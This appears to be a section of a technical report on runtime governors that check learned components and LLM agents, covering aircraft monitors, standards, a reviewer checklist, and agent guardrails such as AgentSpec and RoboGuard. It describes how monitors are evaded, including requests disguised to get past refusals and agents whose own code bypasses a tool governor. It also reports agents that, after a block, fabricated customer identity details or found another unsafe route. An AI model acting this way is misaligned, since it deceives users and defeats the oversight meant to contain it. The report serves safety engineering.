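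Other groups have worked on monitors for learned components in aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) reports a 2021 live demonstration of a learned collision-avoidance system and concludes that the system needs a monitor because of its relatively high number of failures. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, analyses a network that guides an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts an integrity check from satellite navigation to a camera-based landing system. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

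### Breaches avoided and tasks completed

A governor can score almost perfectly on safety by stopping the system from doing anything. Qin and colleagues found this when they tested a shield that checked each of a robot's actions. It reduced violations by 98 to 100 percent on five of six tasks and by 35 percent on the sixth. But with the shield on, the robot completed none of the tasks, which their metrics did not capture because they covered only violations, blocked actions and computing time.

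The shield had two defects. The designers had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the robot's workspace, and the software widened it by 8 cm on every side. When the arm was inside the zone, the shield replaced the whole action with zeros, so the arm couldn't move out. The software also read the arm's position from a data field that nothing filled. It therefore used the default position of zero, which was inside the forbidden zone, and blocked every action.

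Correcting the position data was not enough, because the misplaced zone still blocked the robot on 75 to 100 percent of steps. This share of blocked steps is much better evidence that the shield had disabled the robot than the completion figures are. Only one task in that test had a trained controller that ever succeeded without the shield, and it succeeded in 2 percent of attempts.

Two simple checks would have revealed the defects. The designers could have replayed a movement they knew to be safe and confirmed that the shield allowed it, and they could have compared the position the shield received with the position the simulator reported. Qin and colleagues also found that the shield had never run during training, because nobody had connected it there, and that its "force limit" did not measure force.

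Testers should report safety breaches and completed tasks together, with and without the governor. They can also calculate how a governor that blocks everything would score. If it would score as well as the real one, the measure is inadequate.

Stopping can itself be dangerous, so task completion is partly a measure of safety. An aircraft that halts on a runway may be in the path of one that is landing, so the taxiing team had good reason to treat unnecessary stops as a safety matter.

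### What current standards require

ASTM's F3269-21, the runtime-assurance standard for unmanned aircraft, requires designers to work out where the governor provides protection:

coverage = (all conditions where some fallback works) ∩ (all conditions where some monitor works).

Suppose the driverless car's brakes are adequate on dry and wet roads but not on ice, and its distance sensor works in clear air and light rain but not in fog. The governor then covers neither ice nor fog, and the car must not rely on it in either. The formula doesn't establish that a monitor triggers early enough for a particular fallback, so designers have to check the timing separately.

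The ASTM standard requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor's input to the end of the recovery. The monitor's threshold must leave enough room for the fallback to act before the system becomes unsafe. The fallback must be ready when the monitor selects it and may use only checked data. Designers must also make sure that failures of the governor's own components are detected and handled. The standard recommends, but does not require, an acceptable false-alarm rate and measures against rapid switching, so a reviewer should ask for both.

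F3269-21 is also meant to let developers upgrade the learned component after certification with fewer changes to the approval. This is reasonable if the governor's guarantee holds for any output the component could produce, as in the NASA proof. It is much riskier if the safety case depends on a measured miss rate, because retraining a network can make its monitor less effective, as Terrosi and colleagues found.

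ASTM lists the F3269 standard as active, and the Japanese Standards Association includes it in the 2026 contents of the relevant ASTM volume. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including staff from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, discusses the thinking behind the standard's revision. However, compliance with the standard does not by itself give an aircraft regulatory approval.

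Europe is still preparing its aviation rules on AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine-learning applications that assist people or act under their oversight. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency opened a consultation on its first proposal in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA says the first proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU's AI Act. In September 2026, EASA still presented both this document and a third issue of the guidance as proposals.

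The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a separate document, ED-324/ARP6983, on developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

ED-324 focuses more on the learned component than on a barrier around it. In the outline Cofer presented in 2023, developers define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and test how the trained network responds to new or slightly altered inputs. Cofer judged that complex networks, such as vision networks, could not yet meet the objectives for the most critical uses. He listed runtime assurance among the tools that could help.

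The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published two relevant documents in 2024. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI, including the use of conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard exists.

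### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can ask the following questions about a car, a robot or an aircraft. The evidence for each answer should come from the version of the system that will go into service.

| Question | Evidence that would satisfy a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Which wrong outputs must the governor contain? | A trace from each wrong output to the harm it could cause, including those the governor does not cover |
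| Can the learned component bypass the governor? | A data-flow diagram for every operating mode, and a test in which blocking the governor's output stops all of the component's influence on the actuators |
| Does the envelope exclude the harm? | Recorded or simulated accidents in which the system breached the limit early enough for the fallback to work |
| Does the proof describe the real machine? | A measured worst case for every number in the model, and a check in operation for each one that can change |
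| Does the monitor receive the right data? | Logs that compare its inputs with independent measurements, including units and time stamps |
| Can the system still do its job? | Known safe movements that the governor accepts, and task-completion rates with and without it |
| How many dangerous errors does the monitor miss? | Fault-injection results that count only errors that cause harm without the governor, listed separately for conditions such as dusk and rain |
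| How often does it intervene needlessly? | False alarms per hour of normal operation, and any harm they caused |
| Does the fallback work in time? | The longest measured time from sensor input to a safe state, tested in the situations where the fallback is hardest to carry out |
| What could defeat both the component and the governor? | A list of shared sensors, power supplies, software and assumptions, with a test that disables or corrupts each shared part |
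| What happens if the governor fails? | Tests that stop, delay or corrupt each part, and regular checks in service that exercise each backup separately |
| Do the results still apply after an update? | Repeated tests of the new learned component and the governor together, or a proof that holds for any output the new component can produce |

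## Governing language models that issue commands

Some learned components produce commands as text. An AI agent, for example, is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that take actions such as sending an email, deleting a file, paying an invoice or driving a robot to another room. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, ordinary software runs the call and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step.

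Designers can trace what each of a classifier's labels would do if it were wrong, but they can't do this for an agent that pays a company's bills and can write any email or line of code. Whether a tool call does harm also depends on facts outside the call. *ActGov* (2026) notes that the same argument, such as an account number, can be harmless if the user typed it and malicious if the agent took it from an untrusted email. The stopping rule usually has no equivalent here, because no sensor measures whether a supplier is genuine or whether an email gives away a secret.

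As *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out, a language model's reasoning affects the outside world only through tool calls, so the governor can sit between the proposed call and its execution. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a governor that predicts the state each call would leave the system in. If the policy allows that state, the governor runs the call and records the new state. Otherwise, it blocks the call and returns the reason to the model.

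Waiting usually does less harm here than in a car. An invoice stays unpaid while the governor checks the payment, so blocking the call is often a good enough fallback. Blocking is not good enough if the agent has already deleted the old records and the blocked call would have written the new ones. A governor also works only if the agent has no other way to produce the same effect. If the agent can run its own code, and that code can read the bank password, a governor on the payment tool protects very little because the code could make payments without using that tool.

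### How AgentSpec's rules work

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such policies. Each rule has three working parts:

- The trigger is an event, such as a proposed action, a change in the surroundings or the end of the task.
- The check is a list of conditions. Each one is a short program that looks at the user's request and the history of the run and returns true or false.
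- The enforcement is what happens if every condition is true. AgentSpec can ask the user, stop the agent, run an action chosen in advance, or tell the model which rule it broke and have it choose again.

For the bill-paying agent, designers could write two rules:

```
rule @new_payee
trigger Transfer
check !is_approved_supplier
enforce user_inspection
end

rule @large_payment
trigger Transfer
check amount_over(1000)
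enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If the agent proposes to pay $400 to an unknown account, AgentSpec intercepts the call and evaluates both rules. The first applies, so the payment waits for the user. A single rule containing both conditions would let the payment through, because a rule applies only when all its conditions are true.

The protection a governor provides depends mostly on the conditions it checks. If `is_approved_supplier` compares only names, a false invoice with an approved supplier's name and a new account number will pass. *Trident* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which permission to pay covers only the account in a trusted vendor record and expires after one successful payment.

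### How well the rules worked

Wang, Poskitt and Sun first gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, each covered by one hand-written rule. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333, or 79 percent. The figure rises to 91 percent without two categories in which the agent's programs lacked the requested flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run.

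The AgentSpec paper also tested a simulated household robot. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous tasks in a category, and with AgentSpec it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 59 to 54 percent. One rule, which blocked pouring liquid onto anything not listed as allowed to get wet, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. The car obeyed the law in all eight driving scenarios, but the rules and the scenarios came from the same earlier project. Evaluating the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, in tasks that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

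An independent test was much less favourable. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six governors on 300 dangerous and 300 safe household tasks in a simulator. They disguised the dangerous requests in five ways to get past the model's own refusals. The table shows the results for three of the governors when GPT-4o planned the robot's actions.

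| Governor | How it decides | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks blocked | Governor's time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – | – |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 3.4% | Near zero |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading only the request | Trained classifier | 20.1% | 2.7% | Under 1 s |
| RoboSafe | Conditions generated by a language model | 5.8% | 91.0% | 22.8 s |

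AgentSpec prevented only about a quarter of the harm. It checks actions, not the wording of requests, so disguising the requests should not have been enough to defeat it. More likely, its rules did not cover many of the dangerous actions. RoboSafe, a 2026 system that checks each action just before the robot carries it out, prevented 88 percent of the harm. But it let the robot complete only 11 percent of the safe tasks, compared with 65 percent without a governor.

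Giving a governor more information did not always help. When Wang and colleagues added the robot's camera image to Llama Guard's input, the share of dangerous tasks in which it never intervened rose from 40 to 54 percent. They suggest that the mostly harmless household scenery diluted the warning signs in the text.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

A fixed list of rules doesn't cover the specifics of the room a robot is in. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a two-stage system that addresses this by starting from general rules, such as "do not harm others", and having a language model work out what they require in the current scene.

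In the first stage, the model receives the safety rules, a description of the robot's commands and a map of the regions and objects the robot has found. It never receives the user's messages, so a malicious request cannot influence it directly. It reasons through each rule and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. Suppose there is a person in the region `ground_21`, and the map also contains a doorway. The model might write:

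G(!goto(ground_21))

G(goto(doorway_1) → F(!goto(doorway_1)))

G means "always" and F means "eventually". The first constraint forbids the robot from ever driving to the person's region. The second requires that whenever the robot goes to the doorway, it later does something else. This is meant to stop it from blocking the exit.

In the second stage, conventional software turns the constraints into an automaton, a diagram of states with an arrow for each possible action. It follows the arrows for the proposed plan, one action at a time, and accepts the plan only if it ends in a permitted state:

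| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Hallway, then `ground_21` | Rejected at the second action |
| Doorway | Rejected, because the plan ends there |
| Doorway, then hallway | Accepted |

RoboGuard can check a rule that something must eventually happen because it has the whole finite plan before the robot moves. Schneider's monitors could not enforce such a rule because a run might go on forever.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed, but not that the constraints are right or sufficient. For example, the robot's `inspect` command also drives it to the object being inspected, so keeping the robot out of a region requires constraints on every command that moves it, not just a ban on `goto`.

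The simulation tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, each phrased in ten ways and tried in three environments, for a total of 210 trials per prompting method. The most effective method made the unguarded robot adopt a harmful plan in 92.3 percent of trials, and RoboGuard cut this to 2.3 percent. The rate was 5.2 percent when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it reduced the number of harmful requests that succeeded from 35 out of 35 to zero. Even if the trials were independent, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of 8 percent.

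The failures came from the first stage. In some trials, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the team removed its step-by-step reasoning, the share of harmful plans that got through rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. The planner and the constraint writer both used GPT-4o, so a gap in that model's knowledge could cause both to fail.

RoboGuard also did worse in the independent test. It reduced harm from 47.7 to 23.9 percent of dangerous tasks and took 7.6 seconds per task. That test involved household hazards such as fire and poisoning, whereas the original robot could drive around and inspect objects but not handle them.

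### A successor that uses the camera

RoboGuard depends on an accurate map with named objects. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, removes this requirement. Its system, CORE, gives camera images to a vision-language model, which writes constraints such as "stay out of the area around the wet-floor sign". A second network finds the sign in the image, and the software marks the area on a grid of 20-centimetre squares. A control barrier function then keeps the robot out.

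The team ran 60 simulated trials, half of which would have led the robot somewhere it should not go:

| System | Trials handled correctly |
|---|---|
| CORE, given the correct constraints in advance | 98.3% |
| CORE | 95.0% |
| Rules written before the robot saw the scene | 55.0% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 50.0% |

On a real four-legged robot, CORE handled 26 of 30 trials correctly. Its failures there and in simulation happened because the model missed a constraint or was too strict, or because the software put the forbidden area in the wrong place. In some simulated runs, the model identified the hazard too late. None of the failures came from the control barrier function. In a separate test, the model took 4.1 seconds per picture, during which a robot moving at half a metre per second travels about 2 metres.

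### Fixed rules or a second model

A fixed rule can use anything a program can calculate from the call and the records, such as an amount, an account number or the order of events. It can't express "do not send anything confidential", because that depends on meaning. A second language model acting as a judge can apply a policy written in plain words like this, but it is slower than a fixed rule and its errors are harder to predict.

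Two papers on the AgentTrust system measured the effect of adding a judge to the rules. In the first, *AgentTrust* (2026), the judge reviewed every action that the rules had not blocked. Misses fell about tenfold, but false alarms rose from 2.3 to 9.0 percent on one set of actions and from 2.1 to 4.8 percent on another. The rules took about 2 milliseconds and the judge about 1.6 seconds. In the second, *AgentTrust* (2026), the judge could override the rules only when it was confident. Misses fell from 6.1 to 0.9 percent, and false alarms stayed at 2.1 percent. On attacks that depended mainly on meaning, the rules alone were right 48 percent of the time and four judges about 84 percent.

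Fixed rules can raise more false alarms than a judge. In *StepShield* (2026), a guard based on text patterns raised false alarms on 78 percent of harmless cases, compared with 5.6 percent for a judge.

The best argument for using both is that they tend to miss different things. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 pattern rules and several judges on 560 actions that a governor should block:

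| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

A second judge therefore added much less than its accuracy alone would lead one to expect. The rules missed 53 percent of the actions they should have blocked on cloud-computing tasks, which they had not been written for. Yang stresses that nobody adapted the actions to get past the governors, so the figures are little evidence of how the governors would perform against a determined attacker.

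Some verdicts refer the action to a person, and test results depend heavily on whether these referrals count as catches. One judge's miss rate was 1.4 percent if they did and 9.8 percent if they didn't. The lower figure is fair only if someone reads the referrals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve after many approval requests.

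Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, uses a classifier to check each tool call. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the full system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real calls and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The first stage alone missed 6.6 percent of those actions but wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary calls. The Decoder reports that the agent goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three calls in a row or twenty in total.

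OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its agent Codex, which examines only actions that would cross the boundary of a restricted workspace. The reviewer approves about 99 percent of these actions, and Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than it does under manual approval. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) reports that the reviewer catches 90.3 percent of overeager actions. Keeping the workspace boundary is sensible because it limits the damage when the reviewer is wrong.

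### Rules written by a language model

Writing rules by hand is slow, so designers often have a language model write them. The safety barrier then relies on a learned component again, and if the model gets a rule wrong, the governor enforces the wrong limit.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from descriptions of the risks and, for two of the three agents, example cases. The rules stopped 87 percent of the risky programs and prevented five of the eight driving violations. For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 71 percent. But it also describes the 96 percent as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which is normally the recall, so the rules missed between 4 and 29 percent of them.

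Some of the rules were too broad and others too narrow. A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant, and a rule against collisions made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres. A rule to protect system files covered only the files named in the examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

*NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into rules for checking tool calls. Conventional software enforces these rules exactly as written, including any defects, so *NOMOS* tests them before using them.

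If the model writes the rules before the system goes into service, people can read them and test them on actions known to be safe or dangerous. RoboGuard and CORE generate their rules while the robot is working, when nobody has time to check them. In *Trident*, the model writes a policy at the start of each task, before the agent has read any emails or other outside text. If the agent later proposes a call that the policy does not cover, the governor refers it to the user rather than the model, because otherwise the agent's requests could gradually loosen the policy.

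*ActGov* uses the model only to classify facts, such as where an argument came from, and fixed rules make the decision. A wrong classification can still lead to a wrong decision, but engineers can test a short list of possible answers much more thoroughly than free text.

### Harm from permitted steps

Suppose the bill-paying agent may pay approved suppliers up to $1,000 without asking. It pays a $900 invoice, but the bank's reply times out, so the agent tries again. After six attempts it has paid $5,400. Each payment went to an approved supplier and was under the limit, so a governor that checked each call separately would have allowed all six.

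The governor needs a memory, and what it has to remember depends on the harm:

| Sequence | Why each step passes | What the governor must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Pay one invoice six times | Each payment is small and goes to an approved supplier | Invoices already paid or attempted, and the running total |
| Read the payroll, copy it into a note, email the note to a supplier | The agent may read the payroll, write notes and email suppliers | That the note's contents came from the payroll |
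| Refund a customer without checking the return | The agent may issue refunds | Which checks are complete for this order |
| Use one approval for two payments | The user approved the payee | That the first payment used up the approval |

*Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that blocks a refund until the agent has verified that the returned goods were received. The paper also recommends keeping a running total of spending across calls.

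AgentSpec's conditions can read the history of a run, so designers could add a rule that stops any payment that would take the total above $1,000. The rule would still fail if the six payments happened in six separate tasks, each with an empty history. The total must therefore be kept in a record that outlasts the task and is built from reliable sources. *NOMOS* builds this record only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own account of what it has done. When a payment times out, the governor has no result to record, so it should count the money as spent until the bank confirms otherwise.

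A governor needs to check the contents of events as well as their order. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) combined a monitor that checked whether approvals came before actions with another that read the text of outgoing reports. The order monitor could miss a secret in a report, and the text monitor could not enforce the order because it kept no history. When there are several agents, the governor's record also has to follow data between them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) does this by tracking which earlier events each action depends on, even across agents.

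Overly general rules about sequences can cause many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which generic rules of this kind triggered in 29.3 percent of harmless runs. A rule such as "never email anyone after reading a private file" would stop the agent from doing most office work. Tracking where the contents of each email came from is harder, but it would let the agent read the payroll and then send an unrelated message.

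Blocking bad steps does not ensure that the job gets done. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which governors intercepted up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the model sometimes made up a customer's identity details or found another unsafe way to the same goal. But in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), simple checks before each call raised the number of tasks completed, because they stopped the agent from making incorrect record changes that it could not undo later.
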